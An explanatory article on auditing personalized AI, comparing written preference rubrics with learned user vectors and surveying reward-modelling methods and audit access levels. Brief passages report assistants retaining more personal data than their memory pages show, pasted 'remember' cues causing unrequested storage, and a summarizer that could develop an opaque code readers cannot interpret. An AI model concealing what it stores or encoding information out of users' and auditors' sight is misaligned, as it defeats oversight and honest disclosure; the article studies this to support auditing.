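# Auditing Personalized AI: Readable Preference Specifications Compared with Learned User Representations

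## What is being compared, and what counts as an audit?

Personalized AI systems adjust their output to the individual using them. A chat assistant may keep its answers short for one person and long for another. A recommender system, the software that picks the next video, post or product, orders the same catalogue differently for each account. To do this, a system must represent the person's preferences, which it can do in two main forms. A *readable specification* is text stating what a person or group prefers, which the system uses to guide its behaviour, such as a written profile, a list of principles, or a rubric (a list of criteria for judging a response). A *latent representation* is a set of numbers learned from behaviour that stand for a person's preferences but have no stated meaning. Engineers call the list of numbers for one person a *user vector* or user embedding.

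The form of the record matters to people who want to check the system. A regulator may want to know whether the system works as its operator claims. The user may want to correct errors in the record. Either may suspect that someone has tampered with the record, or that the system has been changing the user's tastes.

### One score for everyone

Most chat models learned what people like from comparisons. An annotator sees a prompt with two responses and picks the better one; the prompt, the winner and the loser make up a *preference pair*. Developers use many such pairs to train a *reward model*, which scores responses by how much it predicts people will prefer them, and then tune the chat model towards high scores. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, present as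 the standard choice in this kind of training:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Here r(A) is the score of response A, and the sigmoid function σ turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 0.5. If A scores 1 point higher than the other response, the predicted probability that A wins is 1 / (1 + 0.37), or 0.73. Only the gap between scores matters, so adding ten to every score changes no prediction. For this reason, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, warns against reading a raw score as an absolute measure.

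The Bradley–Terry formula has no term for the person choosing, so a single reward model treats annotators as interchangeable and their conflicts as noisy readings of one shared truth, as Halpern and colleagues put it. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) makes the same point about leaderboards that rank models by users' votes. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, gives an example in which 60% of annotators like direct answers and 40% like careful caveats. Bradley–Terry fits this with a score gap of about 0.41. The gap would be the same if every annotator were torn and chose the direct answer six times in ten, so it doesn't show whether annotators disagree with one another or are each undecided.

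Tuning then widens the gap. Under the standard method, the tuned model's odds of giving A over B equal its original odds multiplied by e^(β × gap), where β sets how strongly tuning favors the preferred answer. With even starting odds and a β of 10, a 60–40 split among annotators in favor of A becomes odds of about 58 to 1 in the model's answers, so the 40% of people who prefer B almost always get A.

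With more than two candidates, the majority can lose too. Given unlimited comparisons and a score for each response that can be set independently, Bradley–Terry training ranks responses by their Borda score, the chance that a response beats a randomly drawn rival. Suppose 55 people in 100 rank three answers A, B, C and the other 45 rank them B, C, A. Answer A beats each rival 55% of the time. Answer B beats A only 45% of the time but always beats C, so it averages 72.5% and ranks first, although most people prefer A. Halpern and colleagues describe this as rewarding breadth of acceptability over depth of support. That rule may be sensible for many products, but it is built into the training objective, and few people recognize it as a choice. Contributors who understand the rule can also game it through how they label and which comparisons they supply, according to *Open Problems in Differentiable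 Social Choice* (2026).

### What pluralistic alignment asks for

Research on pluralistic alignment treats disagreement as part of what a model should get right. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three versions of it. Suppose a model is asked whether a city should expand its car-free streets, an example from Wu and Bodhwani's (2026) survey, *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*. An *Overton* pluralistic model lays out all the reasonable positions. A *steerable* model, told to put access for people with limited mobility first, follows that priority faithfully. A *distributional* model, asked many times, gives each answer as often as the population would.

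Sources disagree about how to classify personalization. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) classifies it as steerable pluralism, since the model steers to one user's values. Wu and Bodhwani keep it separate, because predicting one person's taste well does not show that a system represents a population's disagreements, or vice versa. Their distinction is more useful to an auditor. In their hypothetical example, two groups of equal size choose option A 80% and 20% of the time, and a model swaps the two rates. The model's overall rate of 50% is exactly right, so an auditor who checked only that figure would pass it, even though its rate for each group is off by 60 percentage points.

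It is unclear whether personalization helps at all. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (Kang, 2026) notes that some studies find gains while others find that non-personalized baselines do as well or better. Another concern is that if everyone gets a model that behaves differently, nobody can hold "the model" to account. Gârbacea's answer is bounded personalization, in which tone and level of detail vary but factual accuracy and safety do not. This defines what may vary but leaves open how to check it, which depends partly on how the system represents the person.

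### Ana in words and in numbers

Consider an invented user, Ana. In readable form, the system holds this rubric for her:

- Keep answers short.
- Give sources for health claims.
- No jokes.

An *executor*, the model or rule that turns a written specification into a decision, applies these lines to each request. It has some latitude because the rubric doesn't specify what counts as short, or whether a remark about sleep is a health claim.

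In latent form, the system stores Ana's preferences as the vector (0.8, −1.5). The numbers are her weights on two *learned reward features*, which are scoring functions that training derives from many people's choices and that all users share. In the general model that Kang analyses, a user's reward for a response is the sum of each feature times that user's weight, and predictions between two responses follow Bradley–Terry. Suppose response A scores 1.0 on the first feature and 0.2 on the second, and response B scores 0.5 and 0.6. Ana's reward for A is 0.8 × 1.0 − 1.5 × 0.2 = 0.5, and for B it is 0.8 × 0.5 − 1.5 × 0.6 = −0.5. The gap is 1, so the model gives a 73% chance that Ana prefers A. For a user with the same first weight but a second weight of +1.5, the rewards are 1.1 and 1.3, so B is slightly favoured. Like the rubric, the vector lets the system score the same response differently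 for different users.

It is unclear what Ana's weight of −1.5 means. She may dislike jokes, but the feature might equally track exclamation marks or a generally chatty style that includes jokes. The sign is also arbitrary. If training had produced the second feature with its sign reversed, Ana's weight would be +1.5 and every prediction would stay the same. Wu and Bodhwani call this an identification problem, since a component that predicts choices well need not correspond to any stable value or social group.

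### Between plain text and a bare vector

Real systems often mix the two. *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) presents value profiles, which are short descriptions of a person's values that a language model infers from past ratings. The profiles are close to the text end because they are readable, but the person need not have written any of the text.

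Commercial assistants with memory are further along this range, because they show users some of what they remember as text but store more. *FORGETMENOT* (Jarin, Le and Markopoulou, 2026) tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and Replika in June and July 2026. The researchers invented two personas with 83 personal attributes each, mentioned those attributes in ordinary conversations, and deleted the chat history. They then compared the memory page a user can open with the assistants' answers to direct questions of the form "Do you remember my…?". On average, the questions recovered 21.2 percentage points more of the attributes than the page displayed. ChatGPT's page covered 39.8% of the attributes and the questions added another 31.3 points, while Gemini and Copilot displayed none. The sample is small, with only two personas on free accounts. The companies do not publish how their memory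 works, so it is unknown in what form the assistants store the information they don't display.

Other systems attach named scores to text. Ikeda and Ishikawa (2026), in *Where the Evidence Lives*, describe Lita, a companion chatbot that they ran for a month with nine colleagues. Lita kept observations about each user on four dimensions, each with a confidence score that started at 0.3. By design, a matching observation would raise the score by 0.1, a contradiction would lower it by 0.15, and only the two highest-scoring entries per dimension would reach the model. Anyone can understand such a record if the score does what its name implies. Lita's score did not, because the matching step split text at spaces, which the Japanese entries lacked, so no confidence score ever rose.

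Systems whose weights have labels such as "verbosity" or "technical depth" come next, and the unlabelled user vector, as in Kang's mathematical model, is at the far end.

### Three separate tests

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit as a systematic examination by a qualified party, which gives assurance that stated information is accurate or that an organization meets the applicable standards. The paper is about the safety of the most capable models, but its definition also applies to personalized AI. An *external audit* is a check against a stated standard by someone who does not run the system, such as a regulator, an academic or a hired firm. The standard may be a law or the operator's own claim, for instance that the memory page lists everything the assistant keeps. The auditor needs at least the system's outputs, and much more for many claims.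 An auditor of Ana's rubric would want to establish its *faithfulness* (that the three lines actually drive the answers) and its *completeness* (that nothing else does). Completeness is usually harder to establish, because the auditor must rule out influences that nobody has disclosed.

In *contestation*, a person challenges what a system holds about them or does to them, and has a way to get it corrected. Ana does the checking, using what she knows about herself as the standard. She needs to see the stored record and have some way to change it. Her experience of using the system is a poor substitute for seeing the record. Lita's users rated its recall of earlier conversations at 66.7% of the scale, although two of its three memory layers had never accumulated anything. They could list what Lita currently held about them, but nothing in the list showed that the underlying store had discarded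 73.6% of its observations. Ikeda and Ishikawa conclude that users can check a system's claims when the evidence is in its behaviour or in themselves, but checking the mechanism took logs and source code. The ratings came from nine colleagues, too few to generalize from, but the point about who holds the evidence does not depend on the ratings.

Detecting manipulation requires a comparison over time, and the comparison depends on the kind of manipulation. *Tampering* means altering a preference record or specification without the consent of the person it serves. Ana, the operator or an outsider can find it by comparing today's record with an earlier one, if someone kept a dated history of changes. Pasted text could provide an opening for tampering. When Jarin and colleagues pasted in documents containing cues such as "remember", the share of attributes that Copilot stored rose from 39.8%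 to 65.1%, although the user had not asked it to save anything. *Preference shaping* means that the system changes what the person wants, whether or not anyone intended it. Detecting it requires a comparison with what Ana would have wanted without the system. No stored record contains that, so an investigator needs data on people over time, and preferably on others whom the system treated differently. An accurate, up-to-date rubric doesn't rule out preference shaping, because if a year of use has changed Ana's tastes, the rubric will list the new ones.

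### Levels of access

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, divided access into black-box (send inputs and observe outputs), grey-box (some internal information), white-box (weights, internal activations and the freedom to retrain) and outside-the-box (code, documentation and training data). *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) instead counts training data as white-box, while *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) observes that white-box access typically excludes it. Listing what the auditor can access avoids confusion over these labels.

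External regulators typically start with outputs alone, which are indispensable as direct evidence of how a particular system behaves. But Casper and colleagues point out that a tester who sees only outputs cannot distinguish a filter from the model behind it, and that a developer who knows the test can correct the tested answers without fixing the underlying flaw. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) found that, in one domain it examined, models reached similar accuracy even though they differed widely in how well their decision process followed an organization's values. If Ana's answers are short and free of jokes, the cause may be her rubric, her vector, or a default applied to everyone.

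| What the checker holds | What it shows about Ana's rubric | What it shows about Ana's vector |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Whether answers are short, sourced and free of jokes | The same |
| Stored record | Three sentences Ana can dispute line by line | Two numbers, comparable only with other numbers |
| Code | Whether anything else reaches the executor | How her behaviour became 0.8 and −1.5, and what else enters the score |
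| Weights | How the executor handles a word like "short" | What each learned feature responds to |
| Training data | Whose judgements shaped the executor | Whose choices defined the two features |

Readability and access vary independently. A company can give a model a readable, plain-English profile of Ana with every request and never let her see it. Another can publish its code and weights and let Ana download her vector, which is open to inspection but unreadable. Anyone could rerun the arithmetic, confirm the 73%, set −1.5 to zero and watch which answers change, but the number itself wouldn't tell them what it stands for. Access can also differ between assistants that display memories in the same form. ChatGPT and Claude both offer a page of readable memories. In the *FORGETMENOT* tests, after the same ordinary conversations, pointed questions recovered 31.3 points more than the page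 displayed for ChatGPT, while the difference for Claude was zero.

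## How does a system personalize with a learned user vector?

The method behind a vector like Ana's (0.8, −1.5) is older than chat assistants. It comes from recommender systems, which have to estimate how much people would like things they have never seen.

### Matrix factorization

A film recommender's data can be arranged in a table with one row per user and one column per film, where each cell holds how much that user likes that film. Most cells are empty because each user watches only a small fraction of the catalogue. Matrix factorization fills them in by assuming that a short list of numbers, called a *vector*, for each user and each film can account for the whole table. A predicted score is the *dot product* of the user's vector and the film's vector, calculated by multiplying them position by position and adding the results. For example, a user named Ben might have the vector u =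 (2, 1), while film A has (1, 0) and film B has (0, 1). Ben's score for A is 2 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 2 and his score for B is 2 × 0 + 1 × 1 = 1, so the system recommends A first.

Training starts from arbitrary numbers, compares the predicted scores with people's actual choices, and adjusts the user and film vectors together until the errors stop shrinking. Nobody decides what the positions in the vectors stand for. *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) writes the whole table as P = WR, where W has a row of weights for each user and R has a column for each item, and credits the approach to a 2009 article on recommender systems by Koren, Bell and Volinsky. A table of 1,000 users and 10,000 films has 10 million cells, but with ten numbers for each user and each film, the system stores only 110,000 numbers.

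The system's record of Ben is his row of W. To add a new user, engineers can hold the film vectors fixed and find the row that best fits that person's first few choices. An auditor who opened the file would see an account number followed by a string of decimals, with no headings.

Chat assistants have no catalogue of items. The "item" is a prompt together with a response, and there are too many possible texts to store a vector for each. Bose and colleagues point out that the number of possible texts grows exponentially with length, given a vocabulary of at least 32,000 word fragments. A personalized reward model therefore uses a neural network to compute the item's vector from its text. Two methods of doing this, both from 2024, are routine baselines in later papers.

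### Variational preference learning

Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, treat a person's taste as a hidden variable, z, to be inferred from a handful of past choices. In their version for language models, the steps are:

1. A pretrained language model converts each prompt and response into an embedding, a long list of numbers that summarizes the text.
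2. A second network, the encoder, takes several of Ana's past comparisons and combines them into a probability distribution over z. The distribution gives a best estimate for each coordinate and a spread around it.
3. The system draws a z from that distribution, attaches it to the embedding of a new response, and passes both to a small network that outputs a reward.
4. The gap between two rewards gives the probability of Ana's choice, through the same Bradley–Terry formula as before.

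Training maximizes the following quantity, averaged over draws of z:

log p(choice | A, B, z) − KL( q(z | past choices) ‖ p(z) )

The first term rewards accurate predictions. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the distribution inferred for one person, q, differs from a shared starting distribution, p. Penalizing this difference keeps everyone's z in the same region, so a new user's z is likely to be close to those the reward network was trained on.

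The system needs no further training to fit a new user. The encoder runs once on the person's answers to produce a z, and two to eight answers were enough in the language experiments. The system can store the answers or only the resulting estimates and spreads. If it stores only the estimates and spreads, an auditor would see two rows of numbers per person. From a wide spread, the auditor could tell that the system is unsure about Ana, but not what it is unsure about. These numbers are also harder to interpret than Ben's because the reward network is not a simple sum, so the effect of raising one coordinate depends on the response and on all the other coordinates.

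Poddar and colleagues plotted the z values of two kinds of simulated user, one preferring helpful responses and the other honest ones, and the values formed separate clusters. The researchers could label the clusters because they had designed the users, but an auditor of a live system would see the clusters without labels.

Bose and colleagues found that the codes this method and PAL, the other 2024 method, assigned to a new person barely changed as the person supplied more examples. The finding needs to be replicated because a data-preparation bug affected some results in that set of experiments. If it holds up, a user who answers more questions to correct the system may find that their code hardly changes.

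### PAL: a mix of prototypes

Chen, Rege and colleagues (2024), in *PAL*, start from an idea in psychology, Coombs's ideal point model. Each person has an ideal point in some space of possible responses and prefers whichever response lies closer to it. Learning a separate point for everyone would take a lot of data per person, so PAL learns a small set of shared *prototypes* and describes each user as a blend of them:

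a = Pw, where every weight in w is zero or more and the weights sum to 1

P holds the prototypes, w is the person's mix of them, and a is the resulting ideal point. If three prototypes are at (0, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 4), and Ana's weights are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, her ideal point is (1, 1). Its squared distance is 1 from a response at (1, 2) and 4 from a response at (3, 1). The sigmoid function converts the gap of 3 into a predicted probability of 95% that she prefers the first response. The real method also passes both points through a learned transformation before measuring the distance between them. In a second version, the ideal point depends on the prompt, so the model can represent someone who wants brevity in a recipe but detail in an answer about medication.

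For a new user, the system keeps the prototypes and the transformation fixed and fits only the weights. Before the user has made any choices, the system can use the average of existing users' weights.

PAL's file looks the easiest to interpret of the three so far. It lists Ana as 50% prototype 1, 25% prototype 2 and 25% prototype 3, much like a market researcher's customer segments. But each prototype is a point that training placed, and nobody has described it. The percentages also depend on where the prototypes are. If the second and third prototypes moved out to (8, 0) and (0, 8), Ana's ideal point would still be (1, 1) with weights of 0.75, 0.125 and 0.125. The larger triangle contains the old one, so new weights can preserve every other user's ideal point too. Every prediction can therefore stay the same while Ana goes from 50% prototype 1 to 75%.

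### Reward factorization

In 2025 three groups independently arrived at a simpler design, which is the one behind Ana's vector. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, call theirs PReF. Bose and colleagues call theirs LoRe, and Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, call theirs a reward-feature model. All three score a response with the weighted sum already worked through for Ana:

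r(x, y) = Σ w_k φ_k(x, y)

Here x is the prompt, y is the response, and w_k is the person's weight on feature φ_k. This is matrix factorization again, except that a network computes the item's numbers. Training fits the features and the training users' weights together. The features are then fixed, so only the weights have to be learned for a new person.

Suppose the system is fitting Ana's weights and starts them at (0, 0) because it knows nothing about her. She sees the two responses from the earlier example, A with features 1.0 and 0.2 and B with 0.5 and 0.6, and picks A. The model had given that choice a probability of 0.5, so its error is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The system multiplies this error by the difference between the two responses' features, (0.5, −0.4), and adds the result to her weights. With a step size of 1, her weights become (0.25, −0.20), and the model now gives A a probability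 of about 0.55. Repeating this over all her answers until the weights settle is ordinary logistic regression.

| | Weights it allows | Answers used to fit a new person |
|---|---|---|
| PReF | Any sign, with a penalty on long vectors | 10 to 20, to questions chosen for that person |
| LoRe | Zero or more, summing to 1 | 9 or 50 in two of its experiments |
| Reward-feature model | Any sign | About 30 |

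PReF next asks the question on which predictions from the still-plausible weight vectors differ most. In its tests, 15 questions chosen this way worked as well as more than 40 random ones. LoRe doesn't allow negative weights, so a dislike of jokes has to appear in a user's file as a positive weight on some feature that scores joke-free answers highly.

Because the features are frozen, fitting the weights is a convex problem with no false optima, and a penalty like PReF's ensures that it has exactly one best answer. An auditor who held the features, Ana's choices and the penalty setting could rerun the fit and compare the result with the stored vector. A mismatch would mean that something other than those choices had gone into the stored vector. This is an advantage over a record that can vary from one training run to the next, although the check shows only where the numbers came from.

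The vector usually acts on the output indirectly. In one test by Barreto and colleagues, two chat models wrote 40 candidate responses to each prompt, and the reward model used the person's weights to score them and pick the highest. The chat models did not change. In such a design, Ana's vector can choose among drafts but can't add to them.

The range of preferences the weights can express also depends on who took part in training. Barreto and colleagues show that with a fixed group of raters, part of their bound on the model's error remains no matter how many comparisons each rater supplies. Kang proves a related condition for efficient learning, that the training users' weights must together cover every direction of reward that could change which response is best. If all the raters felt the same way about bullet points, it may be impossible to set the weights to fit a new user who disagrees.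 The way data is collected can also remove disagreement before training begins. Chen and colleagues examined Pick-a-Pic, a large set of choices between AI-generated images for which labellers had followed fixed criteria. Among 12,487 training pairs labelled by more than one person, they found only 701 disagreements.

### What followed in 2026

All of these methods need the person to have compared pairs of responses, and many products have no such comparisons. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) could not test the methods on two of its three families of tasks, because users had a history but no labelled preferences to fit a vector to.

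*MoF* (Park, 2026) instead uses a fixed set of scoring heads shared by all users. A router network computes how much weight each head gets from a person's past queries and preferred responses. A new user requires no fitting, and the system has no parameters dedicated to any individual. If an auditor asked for Ana's vector, the operator might truthfully answer that there isn't one. The stored record would be her history in plain text, and the weights need to exist only while the system is using them.

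*Premier* (2026), a method for image generation, instead builds a new user's vector as a weighted combination of the training users' vectors, because a vector fitted to a few images alone tends to be unstable. Ana's file would then list the weights on other users' vectors, and deleting one of those users' records could change hers. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) combines the variational and factorized approaches.

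*Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) splits each person's weights into a part that everyone shares and a personal deviation. This is the most useful development for an auditor because setting the deviation to zero gives the model's output for a generic user, and the difference between that and the personalized output is what the personal record contributes.

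### Why a single coordinate has no fixed meaning

The example of Ben and his two films shows that the mathematics doesn't support reading each learned feature as a criterion people use, and each weight as how much a person values it. Barreto and colleagues write that features and weights can be read this way, which would let an auditor go through Ana's vector one number at a time.

Rotating every vector by 45 degrees anticlockwise moves film A from (1, 0) to (0.71, 0.71), film B from (0, 1) to (−0.71, 0.71), and Ben from (2, 1) to (0.71, 2.12). His score for A is 0.71 × 0.71 + 2.12 × 0.71 = 2, and his score for B is −0.71 × 0.71 + 2.12 × 0.71 = 1. These are the same scores as before, so the system behaves the same way, but Ben's larger number has moved from the first position to the second. A report that Ben "mainly cares about feature 1" would therefore fit the original vectors but not the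 rotated ones.

Rotation is only one of the available changes. Write the features of all items as a matrix V and a person's weights as w, so that the scores are Vw. For any invertible matrix R, meaning any transformation that another can undo,

(VR)(R⁻¹w) = Vw

Shenfeld and colleagues state this about their own method. *Conditionally Identifiable Latent-Environment Modeling for Out-of-Distribution Recommendation* (2026) proves the equivalent for recommenders, and adds that even unlimited behavioural data would not separate the alternatives, since they all predict the same behaviour. Eldagla and colleagues point out that this matters for interpretation, because one can choose R to make a feature resemble a concept such as "formality" to any degree without changing any prediction.

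Some training rules narrow the choice. PReF penalizes long user vectors, which discourages stretching but not rotation, because rotation leaves every length unchanged. PAL and LoRe require weights to be non-negative and sum to 1, which excludes most rotations, but Ana's two sets of percentages show that this doesn't determine the weights uniquely.

Barreto and colleagues suggest including handcrafted features for agreed qualities such as safety or factuality. A user's weight on such a feature is interpretable only if the learned features are prevented from tracking the same quality. Suppose that feature 1 is the length of the response, feature 2 is learned, and Ana's weights are −1 and 2. If training had instead produced a second feature equal to the old one plus length, weights of −3 and 2 would give identical scores. Ana's recorded aversion to long answers would triple, although feature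 1 would still be labelled correctly and her predicted choices would not change.

### What stays checkable

Predictions stay the same under all of these changes. An auditor with access to the scoring function can compute which of any two responses Ana is predicted to choose and compare that with her actual choice. Probabilities are better for this than raw rewards, which mean nothing on their own. To compare people, Poddar and colleagues convert each reward into the probability that the response would be preferred to a sample of others, which ranges from 0 to 1 for everyone.

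Distances between users' vectors need more careful interpretation. An auditor might want to know whether the system treats Ben more like Chloe, whose vector is (2, 4), or like Dev, whose vector is (4, 1). The table compares the original file, the rotated file, and a stretched file in which every user's first number is multiplied by ten and every film's first number is divided by ten.

| | Original | Rotated by 45° | Stretched |
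|---|---|---|---|
| Ben's vector | (2, 1) | (0.71, 2.12) | (20, 1) |
| Ben's scores for A and B | 2 and 1 | 2 and 1 | 2 and 1 |
| Distance from Ben to Chloe | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Distance from Ben to Dev | 2 | 2 | 20 |

The rotation preserves the distances between people's vectors, but the stretch changes them enough that Dev goes from Ben's nearest neighbour to his furthest. It is safer to compare the scores that each person's vector gives to a fixed list of items. Another option, which Eldagla and colleagues use, is to multiply the weights back through the shared features to get a single direction in the embedding space of the underlying language model. Training does not change this space. The direction for the population as a whole was almost identical across ten random starts on the same data, with a cosine similarity of 0.9999, where 1 means the same direction. Across different splits of the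 data, the similarity was 0.86.

In the same paper, the researchers predicted one person's choices with another person's vector, a check that an auditor could also use. If the vectors capture individual preferences, the predictions should get worse. They got much worse for simulated users whose tastes the researchers had planted, but swapping made practically no difference on two large collections of real people's choices. This doesn't prove that the people had no individual tastes, since the test covered one base model and one way of fitting, but it does show that a file can hold a distinct vector for every user without the vectors personalizing the predictions.

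An auditor can come closest to learning what Ana's −1.5 means by testing the model on chosen items. The auditor writes a plain answer, a copy with a joke added, and a copy with only exclamation marks added. If the joke lowers Ana's predicted reward by 0.9 and the exclamation marks lower it by 0.1, the model predicts that she will prefer the plain answer to the joke version 71% of the time and to the exclamation-mark version 52% of the time. This result describes her whole vector rather than the −1.5 alone, and it would hold in any rotated copy of the file. However, the result also depends on how the items are worded. When Eldagla and colleagues had two language models write contrasting texts for the same concepts from identical instructions, the two sets for "repetition" produced directions that pointed partly opposite ways, although both sets looked correct on inspection. An auditor should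 therefore draw test items from several sources.

It also matters that the items come from outside the company. While preparing LoRe's released code for a comparison, Eldagla and colleagues found that it stored each chosen response as ordinary text but each rejected one as a programming-language list, with brackets and quotation marks. The punctuation alone was enough to identify the chosen response, and all the learned features had converged on that difference. Accuracy on held-out pairs fell from about 98% to about 59% once both responses had the same format. Checking predictions against the held-out data would not have caught the fault, because those pairs also had the brackets, which an outsider's cleanly formatted pairs would have lacked.

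## How does a system personalize with readable text or rubrics?

An auditor can read Ana's preference directly if the system stores it as the line "No jokes", but has to test the model on chosen responses to find out what her weight of −1.5 stands for. The methods differ mainly in who or what writes that line. Ana can write it herself or work it out in a guided conversation, or a language model can infer it from what she has chosen, written or watched.

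### Text from the person

The most direct method is to ask users what they value. PRISM is a dataset of conversations that about 1,500 people in 75 countries had with some 20 chat models. Participants also rated how much they cared about eight attributes of an assistant, such as factuality and creativity, on a scale from 0 to 100. In *Learning to Summarize User Information for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Nam, Wan and colleagues (2026) gave these ratings to a reward model as text, for comparison with their own method. The participant's ratings are then the whole specification, and changing one changes the text the reward model receives.

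Writing a specification from scratch is harder. Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025), in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, point out that the average user struggles to write good prompts and may be unaware of some preferences. Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, go further and argue, from psychological research, that people in an unfamiliar situation often don't have a preference to report until they have thought about it. Their system therefore interviews the person. In the first of two studies, 21 participants defined "respectful" behaviour for a software agent that picks apples on a small grid, which it shares with three other agents. The interview had these steps:

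1. The system groups similar recordings of the agent and shows a typical one from each group. The participant comments on whether the behaviour is respectful, and why.
2. A language model reads the comments and proposes which features the participant seems to be using, along with others they might consider. The participant replies, and anyone whose view has changed can return to step 1.
3. The model judges a separate set of recordings, and the system asks about the one with the highest uncertainty, 1 − |p − q|, where p and q are the model's probabilities for "respectful" and "disrespectful". Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give an uncertainty of 0.2, while 0.55 and 0.45 give 0.9, so the system would ask about the latter recording.
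4. To judge new behaviour, the model reads the entire conversation, including every recording the participant explained, and gives whichever answer is more probable.

The conversation took 16 minutes on average, and the resulting definitions varied widely. One participant looked only at whether the agent stayed in its own orchard, while three others each used seven features. Most participants combined features through conditions and priorities.

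The alternatives the model suggested in step 2 also led five participants to reconsider or revise their definitions. Blair and colleagues count this as a benefit of reflection, and it may well be, but it also fits the definition of preference shaping, which doesn't depend on whether the person welcomes the change. An auditor can detect this shaping from the transcript, because it shows which criteria the model proposed before the participant adopted them. A summary of the final definition would omit that information.

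### Text inferred from past choices

Most people won't do an interview for every product they use, so other methods have a language model write the text from existing data. To produce value profiles, Sorensen and colleagues divide each person's past ratings into two parts. One language model, the encoder, reads the first part and writes a short description of the person's values. A second language model, the decoder, uses that description to predict the person's answer to a new question. The researchers train the decoder on the second part of the ratings but don't train the encoder, partly to keep the profiles understandable.

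The decoder never receives the ratings behind the profile, so all its information about the person has to come from the text. In one variant, however, it also received demographic details, which an auditor who read only the profile would miss.

Sorensen and colleagues also tested a version with shared profiles, partly to ease privacy concerns about inferring a profile for each person. They drew 100 profiles at random, selected up to eight of them, and assigned each person the one that best predicted their ratings. In such a system, the text in Ana's file would be readable, but a model would have written it about someone else. If she objected to a line, her own history might contain nothing to support or refute it.

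SynthesizeMe, the method of Ryan and colleagues, tests explanations of Ana's choices before using them to describe her. A language model is given one of her past prompts with both responses, predicts which one she chose, and explains why. The system discards the explanation if the prediction is wrong. It repeats this on ten random subsets of her choices and keeps the set of explanations that best predicts other choices it has held back. The model then turns those explanations into a description of Ana, called a persona. Finally, the system repeats the procedure using the persona to select her most informative past choices, and puts both the persona and those choices into the prompt.

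A wrong explanation can pass this test. With two responses, a random guess is right half the time, and the wrong explanation that Ana likes a formal tone may still lead a model to predict correctly that she will choose a short, plain answer. Checking against held-back choices removes some of these errors, but the method often has only 5 to 15 choices per person.

Ryan and colleagues therefore compared personas with the sentence or two that PRISM participants had written about what they most wanted from a chat model. They asked another model, GPT-4o mini, whether a given statement and persona strongly matched. Personas matched their own subject's statement more often than a random participant's. But with the two larger models, nearly half of the random pairings were also judged strong matches, so either the judge was lenient or many personas were general enough to fit a stranger.

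### PLUS: training the writer and the reader together

Sorensen and colleagues train only the model that reads the profile. Nam and colleagues train the writer as well, in a method called PLUS (Preference Learning Using Summarization). It works as follows:

1. A language model, the summarizer, reads a few of Ana's past conversations and writes a summary, z. Its instructions set a limit of 50 or 100 words, depending on the dataset.
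2. The reward model reads z and scores two responses from another of her comparisons. It doesn't see the past conversations.
3. The gap between the scores, r(A | z) − r(B | z), gives the probability that Ana prefers response A, through the same Bradley–Terry formula as before.
4. The system updates the summarizer so that summaries leading to good predictions become more likely. It then updates the reward model to predict better from the summaries, and starts again with new examples.

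Both models are working on the same objective, which is to minimize

L = −log σ( r(chosen | z) − r(rejected | z) )

The reward model can learn this directly from labelled examples, but the summarizer has no correct summaries to learn from, and the system can only measure a summary's usefulness once it is complete. Nam and colleagues therefore train the summarizer with reinforcement learning. It writes a whole summary and receives a reward equal to −L, the logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to Ana's actual choice.

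Suppose Ana chose response A, which was short and had no jokes. With the summary "Ana likes helpful answers", the reward model might score A only 0.2 above the other response. That gives her choice a probability of 55% and the summarizer a reward of −0.60. With "Ana likes short answers without jokes", the gap might be 2, which raises the probability to 88% and the reward to −0.13. Over many examples, training shifts the summarizer towards summaries like the second.

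Training the summarizer made a difference on a test dataset where half the users want to hear about cats and half about dogs. For some users, the untrained summarizer described a preference for short, factual information, which was irrelevant to the choice. A summary from the trained summarizer identified an interest in cats and excluded dogs.

Unlike variational preference learning, the PLUS summarizer can also work from ordinary conversations in which the person saw only one response at a time. Training PLUS still requires pairs of chosen and rejected responses, but an operator could then use it to generate summaries for customers who had never compared responses.

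The operator's instructions influence what the summaries cover. For PRISM, the researchers told the summarizer that preferences typically vary in verbosity, diversity and language fluency, and the summaries they published are mostly about detail, brevity and diverse perspectives. If a log kept the summaries but not the instruction, this emphasis would look like a finding about the user.

### Why predictive text may not inform a reader

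PLUS rewards the summarizer only for how well the reward model predicts, not for whether Ana would understand her summary or agree with it. Suppose the summarizer wrote "blue" for everyone who likes cats and "green" for everyone who likes dogs. Because the reward model trains alongside the summarizer, it could learn this code and predict as well as if the summaries had named the animals, but Ana might learn nothing from reading hers.

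The summaries stay close to ordinary English because the summarizer starts as a general language model instructed to describe the user, and training penalizes it for moving away from that model's original behaviour. The penalty is a coefficient times the logarithm of how much likelier the summary has become. Nam and colleagues found that a coefficient of only 0.001 worked better on two of their datasets. At that setting, a summary that training has made a million times likelier incurs a penalty of 0.001 × 13.8, or about 0.014. Raising the predicted probability of Ana's choice from 55% to 88% gains 0.47, so the penalty would do little to keep the summarizer from developing a code that improved predictions.

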